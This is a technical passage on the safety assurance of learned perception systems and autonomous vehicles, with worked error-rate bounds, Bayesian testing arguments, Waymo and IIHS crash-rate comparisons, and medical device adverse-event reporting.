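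The guidance also applies to learned components that don't detect objects. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to improve performance and is outside the scope of ISO 21448. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* applies ISO/PAS 8800, together with ISO 26262, to a learned component that estimates a battery's charge. An output insufficiency there would be a wrong estimate, which the analyst would have to trace through the battery's control system instead of a tracker and planner.

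ISO/PAS 8800 leaves hazard analysis to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the document therefore assumes someone has already translated the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the component. It argues that no one has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive the car themselves but may ask a driver to take over. An engineer can follow ISO/PAS 8800 carefully and still not know whether a detector is allowed to miss 5% of cars or 0.005%.

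### From a vehicle's hazard to a detector's errors

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) found safety cases that had a crash rate for the vehicle and a detection rate for the component, but no argument connecting the two. In *The missing link*, they propose a template for this argument, called the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP).

The method starts with a hazard and works back to the detector. Suppose a vehicle is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The hazard is that it turns in front of a car that is too close to stop, which would cause a crash. Engineers work out which sequences of detector errors could make it turn, such as missing the oncoming car or placing it too far away for several frames in a row. (A frame is one sensor reading together with the detector's output.) The driving scenario and these sequences together form a "hazardous misperception pattern".

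For each pattern i, the analyst estimates upper limits for three quantities:

- Exposure, Eᵢ, is the probability that a randomly chosen moment of driving is the end of such a scenario.
- The misperception rate, Mᵢ, is the probability that the scenario contains a dangerous sequence of errors.
- The crash rate, Cᵢ, is the probability that a scenario with such a sequence ends in a crash.

The probability that a given moment is a crash caused by the detector is then at most

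(C₁ × M₁ × E₁) + (C₂ × M₂ × E₂) + … + R.

The residual, R, covers crashes that fit none of the listed patterns and needs its own evidence. For each scenario, the analyst also has to show that no other sequence of errors could cause a crash. Patterns must not overlap, or the sum would count some crashes twice, so engineers treat any overlap as a separate pattern. They can then treat the total as a risk budget and allow more risk from one pattern if they reduce the risk from another.

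The bound assumes that everything except the detector works as designed. It also does not distinguish crashes by severity, although Salay and colleagues suggest a separate calculation for each severity class. In the left-turn example, a faster oncoming car would make the crash more severe, and fewer missed frames might be enough to cause it.

The misperception rate is usually the hardest of the three quantities to measure, because a good detector rarely produces a dangerous sequence. Salay and colleagues split each scenario by conditions that affect perception, such as rain, darkness or crowding. They multiply the misperception rate in each condition by the share of scenarios with that condition, then add the results. General weather statistics may give the wrong share because rain, for example, is more common in scenarios with a slippery road than in driving as a whole.

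The calculation ends with "risk-aware performance metrics", each of which is the share of test frames from one scenario and one condition that contain a particular error. For a vehicle approaching a stopped car, the metric counts only misses of that car. It excludes a missed cyclist on the pavement, though that miss could count in the metric for another pattern. After retraining the detector, engineers can rerun the same tests and recalculate the bound without changing the rest of the argument.

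### A lidar detector and a stopped car

Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern, a stopped car ahead. Their detector, PointPillars, finds objects in lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses). The test frames came from KITTI, a public dataset recorded mainly around Karlsruhe, and represent daytime driving in clear summer weather. The vehicle travels at up to 40 km/h and processes ten frames a second.

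In normal operation the vehicle starts braking 34.7 m from the stopped car, slows at 2.01 m/s² and stops 4 m short of it. This takes 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. If the vehicle loses track of the car, it stops braking and may speed up. The worst place for this to happen is 19.65 m from the car, when the vehicle has slowed to 29 km/h. After 0.48 seconds of unwanted acceleration, it is travelling at 34 km/h and is 15.5 m from the car, almost exactly the distance it needs to stop with its hardest braking, 2.86 m/s².

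An interruption of 0.48 seconds corresponds to five frames. The tracker keeps tracking a car until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, so a crash requires at least 5 + 9 = 14 missed frames.

The next step is to find how often the detector misses the car ahead in a single frame. Salay and colleagues tested ordinary and crowded scenes separately, where a crowded scene has more than ten objects within 40 m. They allowed for limited data by using the upper end of a 99% confidence interval. For a measured miss rate m from n frames, this is

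p = m + 2.58 × √(m × (1 − m) / n).

For crowded scenes, p = 0.045 + 2.58 × √(0.045 × 0.955 / 67) = 0.110. If misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is the sum of

[55! / (k! × (55 − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ

for k from 14 to 55.

| Quantity | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 0.052 | 0.045 |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 0.067 | 0.110 |
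| Probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Upper bound on the share of scenes | 0.973 | 0.043 |
| Contribution to the misperception rate | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵, or about one approach in 10,000. Salay and colleagues cautiously set the crash rate to 1, as if any 14 misses led to a crash. For exposure, they assumed a stopped car at every junction and 500 m between junctions. The vehicle covers 1.11 m per frame at full speed, so exposure is 1.11/500 = 0.0022. The bound for this pattern is therefore

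1 × (9.98 × 10⁻⁵) × 0.0022 = 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

An hour of driving has 36,000 frames, so the upper bound is about 0.008 crashes an hour, or one crash every 126 hours. It covers only one pattern and excludes the residual, so it is not a forecast or a bound on all of the detector's crashes.

Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the bound because the test included so few of them. They make up only about 3.5% of the data, and the detector's measured miss rate was slightly lower in them. However, that rate of 0.045 represents three misses in 67 frames, which is compatible with a much higher true rate. If the test had measured the same miss rate over 1,479 crowded frames, the bound would fall to about one crash every 1,100 hours.

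The formula for the confidence interval is also unreliable with only three misses. An exact 99% interval for three misses in 67 frames extends to 0.154 instead of 0.110, which would raise the bound to about one crash every eight hours. The most useful next step would therefore be to collect more frames of crowded scenes, a need that is not apparent from the detector's average miss rate of about 5%.

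The bound also depends on parts of the vehicle unrelated to perception, such as the brakes. A maximum braking rate of 2.86 m/s² is low. If the vehicle could brake at 7 m/s², an interruption would have to last about 0.9 seconds to cause a crash, and the detector would have to miss 18 frames instead of 14. The bound would be about 160 times lower with the same detector and the same test results.

### When one miss predicts the next

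The calculation assumes that missing a car in one frame doesn't make a miss in the next frame more likely, which is doubtful. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that misses are correlated over time because they depend mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings. For example, a detector that misses a car because it has an odd shape or a poorly reflecting surface will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later.

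Kaul and colleagues found that a detector missed a real car in the vehicle's lane for 160 frames, or about 16 seconds, in a public dataset recorded at ten frames a second. Even a detector that missed half of all frames, each independently, would have about a 1 in 10⁴⁸ chance of missing 160 given frames in a row. This miss was fairly harmless because both vehicles were slowing to a stop and the required deceleration peaked at 2.4 m/s². If the car had been stationary and the vehicle had been moving at full speed, the miss would have lasted long enough for a crash.

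Salay and colleagues consider independence appropriate for typical cars, but expect that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. They suggest separate formulas for typical and unusual cars but don't calculate the effect. The table shows the effect for their lidar case, using their exposure of 0.0022.

| Assumption about misses | Crashes per frame | Average time between crashes |
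|---|---|---|
| Independent, at the measured miss rates | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 21,000 hours |
| Independent, at the upper bounds | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 126 hours |
| As above, plus 1 car in 10,000 that the detector never finds | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 63 hours |
| As above, plus 1 car in 1,000 that the detector never finds | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 11 hours |
| A miss in one frame means a miss in every frame, at the measured rates | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 15 minutes |

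The first and last rows use the same measured miss rates, but their results differ by a factor of almost 90,000. Scoring frames one at a time cannot show which row is closest to the truth. If the detector misses one car in 1,000 in every frame, those cars add only 0.1 percentage points to a miss rate of about 5%.

If misses were independent, the tracker would almost never lose a car. At a miss rate of 5.2%, the detector would miss nine frames in a row in about one approach in eight billion. The bound is far higher because it counts any 14 misses as a crash, even when they are scattered and the tracker would bridge every gap. It exaggerates the danger from scattered misses and leaves out persistent misses, which are probably the main cause of real crashes. These two errors work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

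Longer runs of missed frames also cause faster impacts. With 14 missed frames at the worst moment, the vehicle hits the stopped car at less than 5 km/h, which would rarely injure anyone. With 19, it hits the car at about 28 km/h, and if the detector never finds the car, at 40 km/h. An analyst who wants to bound injuries rather than all contact should base the missed-frame threshold on impact speed and treat cars that the detector never finds as a separate class.

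The tracker's memory can't help if the detector hasn't yet found the car. If a stopped car comes into view around a bend, 25 m ahead of a vehicle at full speed, four missed frames are enough to cause a crash with these brakes. The tracker can help with misses that begin after the detector has found the car. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* proposes giving each tracked object a hidden property, "detectable", that tends to persist from frame to frame. A few misses in a row are then weaker evidence that the object has gone, which justifies keeping it in memory for longer.

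In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) reused the stopped-car case with a camera detector and a different dataset. After they excluded two sets of conditions in which the detector was unreliable, its miss rate was 0.23 per frame. They describe the same requirement of nine missed frames plus five, but put the single-frame rate directly into the bound, which amounts to assuming that if the detector misses a car in one frame, it misses it in every frame. Their result is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ per frame, or a crash about every three minutes.

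That figure is almost certainly too high, since many single misses last only a moment, and no real developer would accept it. But replacing it with the formula that assumes misses are independent would swap one untested assumption for another. A better method would be to measure the misperception rate over whole approaches, by recording many drives towards stopped cars and counting those in which the detector's misses would have interrupted braking for long enough. This requires far more recordings, and they must be continuous, but the result would not depend on a guess about how misses cluster.

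### Training a detector to avoid harmful errors

Engineers can also use the link between errors and harm during training. *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems* (Corso, Katz and colleagues, 2022) does this for a system that helps an aircraft avoid others. A neural network searches camera images of the sky for an intruding aircraft, and a controller can order a climb or a descent.

The first step is to calculate ρ(s, e), the risk of making error e in situation s. The situation includes the other aircraft's relative height and the time until the two aircraft meet. The calculation works backwards from the moment of meeting, when a small vertical separation carries a large penalty. At each earlier moment, it accounts for what the controller would do with or without a detection and how likely further misses are. The setting α controls how much weight bad outcomes receive, from the average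 outcome at 0 to only the worst ones at 1.

One way to use this function is to add it to the training loss:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × ρ(s, e),

where λ sets the importance of risk. Corso and colleagues illustrate the effect with a camera that watches a pendulum while a motor tries to keep it upright. If the pendulum leans to the right, an estimate that it leans further right still makes the motor push the correct way. An equally large error in the other direction can make the motor do nothing. An ordinary squared loss penalises both errors equally, while the added term penalises the second one more.

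The other way is to collect more training images of situations where an error matters. Corso and colleagues weight each situation by the risk under the worst possible error minus the risk with no error. If a collision is already unavoidable, the risk is high but the weight is low, because detecting the other aircraft would not help. The weight is greatest when the collision can still be avoided, but only if the detector detects the other aircraft now.

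Each version of the detector was trained three times on 10,000 simulated pictures, then run with the controller in 1,000 simulated encounters. All the encounters were close to head-on, and the two aircraft would come within 100 m horizontally and 50 m vertically if neither acted. The table shows the change in the number of these near-collisions.

| Training method | Near-collisions, compared with ordinary training | Recall | Precision |
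|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Risk term in the loss | Slightly fewer | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| More pictures of risky situations | 33% fewer | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Both | 37% fewer | 0.39 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement came from the choice of pictures, and the risk term added little. Recall on ordinary test pictures differed by only 0.01, which is within the variation between training runs, so an engineer who compared the detectors by recall might have discarded the safer one. Precision was also about the same, so the safer detectors were not simply reporting aircraft everywhere.

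The 37% applies to simulated encounters that were already dangerous, and doesn't show how many near-collisions the system would prevent per flight hour. When calculating risk, Corso and colleagues also assumed that the chance of a miss depends only on the current situation, which leaves out the persistent misses that cause problems in the lidar case. The test didn't rely on this assumption, because the trained detectors processed images throughout each encounter. But if some aircraft are persistently hard to see, the risk function would underestimate the danger of missing them.

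A high α made training worse in the pendulum experiment. Corso and colleagues suggest that if the calculation always assumes the worst outcome, every situation looks hopeless and no error appears worth avoiding. The weights also depend on the controller. If the aircraft could climb faster, it could begin avoiding other aircraft later, and the most valuable training pictures would show them at closer range.

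Corso and colleagues gave false alarms no weight in this design because they judged that false alarms made the system less efficient without affecting collision risk. That judgment would be wrong for a car, which can be hit from behind if it brakes for an object that isn't there. A risk function for the city vehicle would need to give weight to both false alarms and missed detections.

Kaul and colleagues describe related methods for road vehicles, including a safety-aware training loss for pedestrian detectors and a way to make 3D detectors more reliable in critical zones around the vehicle. They note that these methods target particular classes of object, whereas their own 2026 scores apply to any class and need no planner. Engineers could therefore use the scores to pick out recordings for further training, much as Corso and colleagues chose their pictures. Choosing recordings by these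 scores would favour errors that need hard braking or steering, and engineers would still have to run the retrained detector in a complete vehicle or simulation to see whether it causes fewer crashes.

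## Estimating how often harm occurs

When a complete vehicle drives on public roads, an analyst can calculate a rate of harm by dividing the number of people it hurts by the miles it covers. This method works well for common events such as scraped bumpers but badly for deaths, because even a large fleet may not have had any.

### What a record without deaths can show

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death, and each mile has the same small, independent probability p of causing one. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn). The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

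e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

After three million miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence bound on a fleet's death rate is one death per million miles. If the true rate were higher, the fleet would have had less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a death. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound, because calculating that probability also requires a prior belief about the rate.

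The US traffic death rate in 2025 was 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, according to a press release from NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, titled *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. A fleet would have to drive 2.996/(1.10 × 10⁻⁸) = 272 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred test vehicles driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. The required distance grows as the US death rate falls. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would require 303 million miles.

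The distance is inversely proportional to the rate, so minor harm, which is more common, is much easier to bound. The first two human rates in the table come from *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund. The third is a benchmark from Waymo, a robotaxi company. These three count vehicles in crashes on city streets, while the last counts deaths on all US roads.

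| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without any such harm |
|---|---|---|
| Crash reported to the police | 4.06 | 740,000 |
| Crash with an injury | 1.49 | 2 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death | 0.011 | 272 million |

A fleet that is safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. If its true death rate is half the human rate, it has only a 22% chance of driving 272 million miles without a death. A single death raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the fleet would then need 431 million miles in total to pass.

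Estimating a fleet's deaths from its minor crashes takes fewer miles than counting deaths, but it assumes that the fleet's crashes are of the same kinds as human drivers' crashes. Human drivers have roughly 370 police-reported crash involvements for each death. If the same ratio held for a fleet with a third as many crashes, it would have a third as many deaths. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compared the mix of crash types for driverless vehicles and human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes made up 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share of crashes for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on the definitions, and crashes while turning across another vehicle's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share. With such a different mix, the ratio of deaths to crashes could be higher or lower than for human drivers.

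### Conservative Bayesian inference

Developers know something about a vehicle before its first public mile, and the zero-event bound ignores it. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use that knowledge in a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, a probability distribution over all possible death rates, and updates it with the test results. Few assessors could justify a complete distribution, so this method asks for only three numbers:

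- ε is the developers' target, for example 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile, a hundredth of the human rate in 2013.
- θ is the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the vehicle meets the target.
- p_l is the lowest plausible rate, for example 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre can burst however good the software is.

Infinitely many priors fit these numbers. The method uses the one that leaves the least confidence in the safety claim after the test. If nobody has died, this prior has only two possible rates. It puts probability θ on the target itself, the worst rate that still meets it. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above the claimed limit p, where an unsafe vehicle is most likely to survive the test undetected. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is below p is at least

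θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Suppose the claim is that the vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers were in 2013, so p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, and θ is 0.9. The odds that the vehicle meets its target start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. That takes 69 million miles without a death. The zero-event bound, used in a RAND Corporation study, gives 275 million miles for the same claim.

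One objection is that the conclusion depends too heavily on the prior. The vehicle needs 476 million miles with θ = 0.1, 273 million with θ = 0.5, and none with θ = 0.95. An assessor who starts at 90% has already assumed most of what the test should establish, including that the vehicle is very likely a hundred times safer than a human driver.

Zhao and colleagues suggest several sources for θ. One is verification of a simple safety subsystem that has no learned components and can stop the vehicle. Another is the record of similar systems, in particular the share of systems passing the same checks that later proved free of safety faults. They concede that such evidence may not support a belief about a target as low as the one in their example. They also point out that convenient priors contain hidden assumptions, which matter greatly when a test produces few or no failures.

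*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) objects that the Jeffreys prior, a common default, favours rates near zero, and argues that someone with no prior knowledge should treat all rates as equally likely. But a flat prior over every probability from 0 to 1 per mile puts nearly all its weight on vehicles that would kill someone within a few hundred miles. Conservative Bayesian inference at least requires the assessor to state their prior belief openly. A regulator should ask for the result at several values of θ, and for the evidence for the value the developer prefers.

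After a death, the method requires a very long test distance. To support a limit of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ with one death and θ = 0.9, the vehicle needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a flat prior. The worst-case prior now puts its 90% on p_l, a rate so low that the vehicle would hardly ever kill anyone, so one death is strong evidence against that rate. Raising p_l from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹² would cut the distance to 2.2 billion miles, although testing could not distinguish the two rates.

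Zhao and colleagues also consider a new software version or a new city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. It needs about 19 million if the assessor is 99% confident, and about 170 million at 80%. The last figure is more than the 69 million the old version needed, because the assessor has a strong belief about the old version's safety but can only compare the new version with the old one.

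*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a related calculation to a vehicle that has driven through the winter and will now drive in summer. In the example, the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because difficult situations make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. A thousand winter situations without a failure then provide only as much evidence as about 120 summer ones. Extra winter evidence also helps less and less, because it cannot remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is more dangerous.

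### Testing chosen scenarios

Most developers avoid some of these miles by staging dangerous situations, usually in simulation. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, argue that this practice lacks a theory connecting its results to risk on the road. Even if a vehicle passes every scenario on a list, testers can't tell from that alone when they can stop testing or how often the vehicle will still fail.

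To get an overall failure rate, they weight the failure rate in each type of scenario by that scenario's share of real driving, as in the lidar calculation for ordinary and crowded scenes. As an invented example, suppose a vehicle fails in 1% of cases where a car cuts in during fog, and these cases make up one in 100,000 of the situations it meets. It also fails at one in 100,000 ordinary pedestrian crossings, which make up half of all situations. The fog cases contribute 10⁻⁷ to the overall failure rate and the crossings contribute 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is fifty times as much. Engineers who saw only the failure rate for each scenario would focus on the fog cases.

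A study of large IBM systems found that over 60% of faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure once in 5,000 years of operation on average. Fixing many of these may improve safety less than fixing one fault that often causes failures. Testing chosen scenarios can find some dangerous faults sooner than ordinary driving would, and others later. If testers divide their effort equally among 100 types of scenario, each type gets 1% of the tests. A fault confined to a type that makes up 0.1% of driving then gets ten times as many tests as it would on the road, but one confined to a type that makes up 20% of driving gets a twentieth as many.

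Simulation adds another source of error. Zhao and colleagues imagine 17 near-misses in 500 situations on the road (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated situations (2.25%). The simulator fails their fidelity test, which requires at least 95% confidence that the two estimates are within two percentage points. An improved simulator gives 2.9% and passes. The testers then run 50,000 simulations and get a 95% interval of 2.7% to 3.0% for the near-miss rate.

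That interval describes the simulator. The 500 road situations alone support only a range of about 1.8% to 5.0%, which more simulations would not narrow. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their check works even less well for rare failures, since a small road sample will usually contain none. Scenario tests are still a good way to find faults before they hurt someone, but deriving a crash rate from them requires measurements of how often each scenario occurs and separate evidence that the simulator is realistic.

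### Crash records and unequal reporting rules

Robotaxis have now driven far enough for analysts to count crashes directly. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required American operators to report crashes, and until June 2025 they had to report any physical contact, however slight. Human drivers usually have to report a crash only if someone is hurt or the damage exceeds a threshold, typically $1,000, and they fail to report more than half of all crashes.

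To make the two records comparable, Teoh and colleagues read the operators' narratives for July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents on private property, those with a human driving and those that were not crashes, such as a parking gate hitting the roof. For each of the remaining 736, they asked, "Would a reasonable person have reported this incident to police?" They disregarded the cost of the sensors and the company branding on the vehicle, and always counted an incident as reportable if an airbag deployed. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each classification, and all three discussed the incidents on which two did not agree.

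The answer was yes for 80 crashes and maybe for 79, together 22% of the total. Driverless Waymo vehicles had 64 of these 159 crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%).

Without this filtering, the conclusion reverses. Driverless Waymo vehicles were involved in 372 of the 736 crashes, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate. The result therefore depends on the researchers' judgement, but small changes in that judgement would not reverse it. They counted 17% of the 372 crashes, and would have had to count 203, or 55%, for Waymo's rate to match the human rate.

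Jang had a language model apply a similar rule and compared the results with the IIHS coding. On a comparable set of crashes, the model classified 27% as reportable or possibly reportable. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, its rate would still be 61% lower than the human rate. Jang also found that the operator-written narratives omit information. In 237 of 512 crashes where the form named a police agency, the model classified the crash as not reportable and the narrative did not mention the police. However, Teoh and colleagues found that the form showed police involvement in only 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable, which suggests that their count is too high.

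The estimates for particular kinds of crash are less reliable than the overall figure. Waymo vehicles ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers, but this is based on two crashes. They collided with cyclists at 1.19 times the human rate, based on three crashes, with an interval of 0.38 to 3.69. None of the Waymo crashes was fatal, but human drivers would average only 1.1 involvements in fatal crashes over 50 million miles, with a one in three chance of none.

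The results also do not apply to other companies. The researchers counted 50 crashes involving Cruise, whose robotaxi dragged the pedestrian in San Francisco, but Cruise did not publish comparable mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as calling these cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

### City differences and mismatched roads

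The 68% average conceals a large spread between cities.

| City | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The Austin figure is nearly worthless because it comes from two crashes in about half a million miles, which gives a 95% interval for Waymo's rate of 0.4 to 13 crashes per million miles. The San Francisco figure is more informative. Waymo's rate there is only moderately higher than in Phoenix, but the human rate is about half the Phoenix rate. Streetsblog (2026), a transport news site, suggested that inconsistent police reporting might explain this. The choice of roads probably matters too, because the human figures for San Francisco cover the whole urban area, including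 Oakland, whereas Waymo drove mainly in the city.

Waymo's figures support this explanation. The company publishes a human benchmark for injury crashes in each city, weighted towards the districts where its vehicles drive most. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. The next table divides the IIHS rates by 0.68 to make the same correction.

| City | IIHS human injury crashes per million miles | After correction | Waymo's benchmark |
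|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

The two sources' benchmarks almost agree in Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ by a factor of 3.6 in San Francisco. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90% below its own benchmark but only 64% below the corrected IIHS rate. Weighting by district is the better method in principle, since dense streets have more crashes for any driver. But it does not account for the time of day, and a single adjustment that changes the baseline this much deserves an independent check, for which Waymo publishes the necessary data.

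### Waymo's figures for serious crashes

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer injury crashes of any kind. It does not report deaths separately, because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result. This fits the zero-event calculation, in which a fleet must drive about as many miles as Waymo has, without a death, just to show that its death rate is no higher than the national rate.

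The 95% reduction corresponds to 55 fewer crashes, which implies three actual crashes against about 58 expected. If the benchmark is exact, a 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. This is strong evidence of a large reduction, but the exact figure is sensitive to small changes in the crash count. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks cases as unknown when no report is available. Three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction to 90%.

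In a post on 24 September 2026, Waymo said that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury. This number is the difference between the estimated 1,023 injury crashes human drivers would have had and the roughly 182 that actually occurred, counting one injured person per crash. Nearly a third of the 1,023 are crashes that Waymo assumes human drivers would not have reported. Without them, the reduction would be about 514 crashes, or 74%. Correcting for unreported crashes is reasonable, but an estimate that depends on the correction this much should not be presented as a minimum.

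According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the vehicles drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. This does not undermine a comparison with people driving in the same districts, but it limits what the figures can predict about other places. Streetsblog objects that human drivers are too low a standard, which is a criticism of the baseline, not the count.

### Involvement, occupancy and software versions

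A crash rate usually includes every vehicle in a crash, whoever caused it. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo vehicle was or may have been the main contributor in only 10 of its 64 crashes. Those 10 should not be compared with all 900,000 human involvements, since many of the human drivers were not the main contributors either. Operators' crash narratives are also a weak basis for assigning cause. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but Jang's language model classified only seven that way from the operator's account.

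If a robotaxi brakes suddenly and the two cars behind it swerve into each other, the robotaxi may have caused the crash without touching either car. Waymo leaves such cases out of its comparison because police data do not count untouched vehicles. That makes the two counts consistent, but neither shows how often the robotaxi caused a crash between other road users.

Counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes can double a rate. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. Nationally, the 2022 figures were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the national rate of 1.9 crashes makes the fleet look much worse than it is.

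Empty vehicles distort injury rates in the fleet's favour because they have no occupants to injure. Nearly half of the Waymo vehicles in the 64 crashes were empty. Jang found that, among crashes above a fixed level of severity, 28% of those with driverless vehicles injured someone, compared with 66% for human drivers. Counting only occupied vehicles raised the driverless figure to 44%, which removed about two-fifths of the gap. Waymo answers that its injury counts include people outside the vehicle, and that airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, are also 82% lower.

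Towing is a poor measure of crash severity. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other party's was, although the automated vehicle was usually the stationary one. Operators tow a vehicle that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of a severe crash, severe reversing crashes seemed ten times as common among driverless vehicles as among human drivers, but no severe reversing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other party's vehicle.

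Waymo also combines results from all its software versions, which gives more data but can hide a bad release. Quartz reported a total of just over 220 million miles through March 2026, so the fleet drove about 50 million in the next three months. At Waymo's average rate, 0.6 serious crashes would be expected over that distance. A release that made them five times as frequent would lead to fewer than three, and the combined figure would barely change. Injury crashes of any severity would give a better warning, because about 34 would be expected and a doubling to 67 would be easy to notice. An analyst should therefore report minor harm by release and serious harm over longer periods, and state which versions each total includes. Even a record with no harm is weak evidence about situations the fleet has not encountered.

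### Adverse-event reports on medical devices

Records of harm from medical devices often lack a measure of use, comparable to miles driven, that would make these comparisons possible. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a public database of reports about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, and doctors and patients may report others. The agency warns that the reports alone cannot establish how often an event occurs or which of two devices is safer, because many events go unreported and nobody records how often each device is used.

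Suppose the database contains 40 reports about one program that looks for bleeding on brain scans and 10 about a competitor. By count, the first program looks worse. But if the first program has analyzed 4 million scans and the competitor 500,000, the rates are 10 and 20 reports per million scans, and the competitor looks worse. If hospitals report only 2% of the first program's errors and 10% of the competitor's, the true error rates are 500 and 200 per million, and the first program is worse. The database would not contain the number of scans or the share of errors that hospitals report.

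Learned components make under-reporting worse, because their most harmful errors can be hard to notice. A radiologist sees at once that the program has crashed, but if it wrongly marks a scan as clear, the bleed may be found days later or never, and the doctor may blame the disease or the radiologist. Investigators can still use the reports to spot and follow up a kind of failure that nobody had considered, or a cluster of complaints after an update.

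A lack of error reports is weak evidence of safety. If hospitals report a share r of all errors, then n scans without a report give a 95% upper bound on the error rate of about 3/(rn). For a million scans, that is 3 errors per million if hospitals report everything, but 300 per million if they report one error in a hundred. A hospital can avoid guessing r by having experts re-read a random sample of the scans that the program marked as clear. If they find no missed bleed in 3,000 scans, the hospital can be 95% confident that at most about one clear result in 1,000 is wrong.

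## Allowing for conditions not seen in development

A hospital that re-reads 3,000 scans and finds no bleed that its diagnostic program missed has evidence about similar scans. If it then buys a scanner that produces noisier images, the program may start to miss bleeds, and the old sample can't be used to detect this. Every frequency estimate has the same limit, because the data behind it come from particular places, seasons and machines. An analyst has to decide how much to allow for conditions that nobody tested.

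### Why a condition may be new

Some conditions lie outside the operational design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car developed for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign. Koopman and Widen argue that a driverless vehicle must refuse to start some trips, and must respond safely when something suddenly forces it out of its domain. If the city vehicle is restricted to clear weather and fog rolls in while it is on a bridge, it still needs a safe way to finish crossing or stop.

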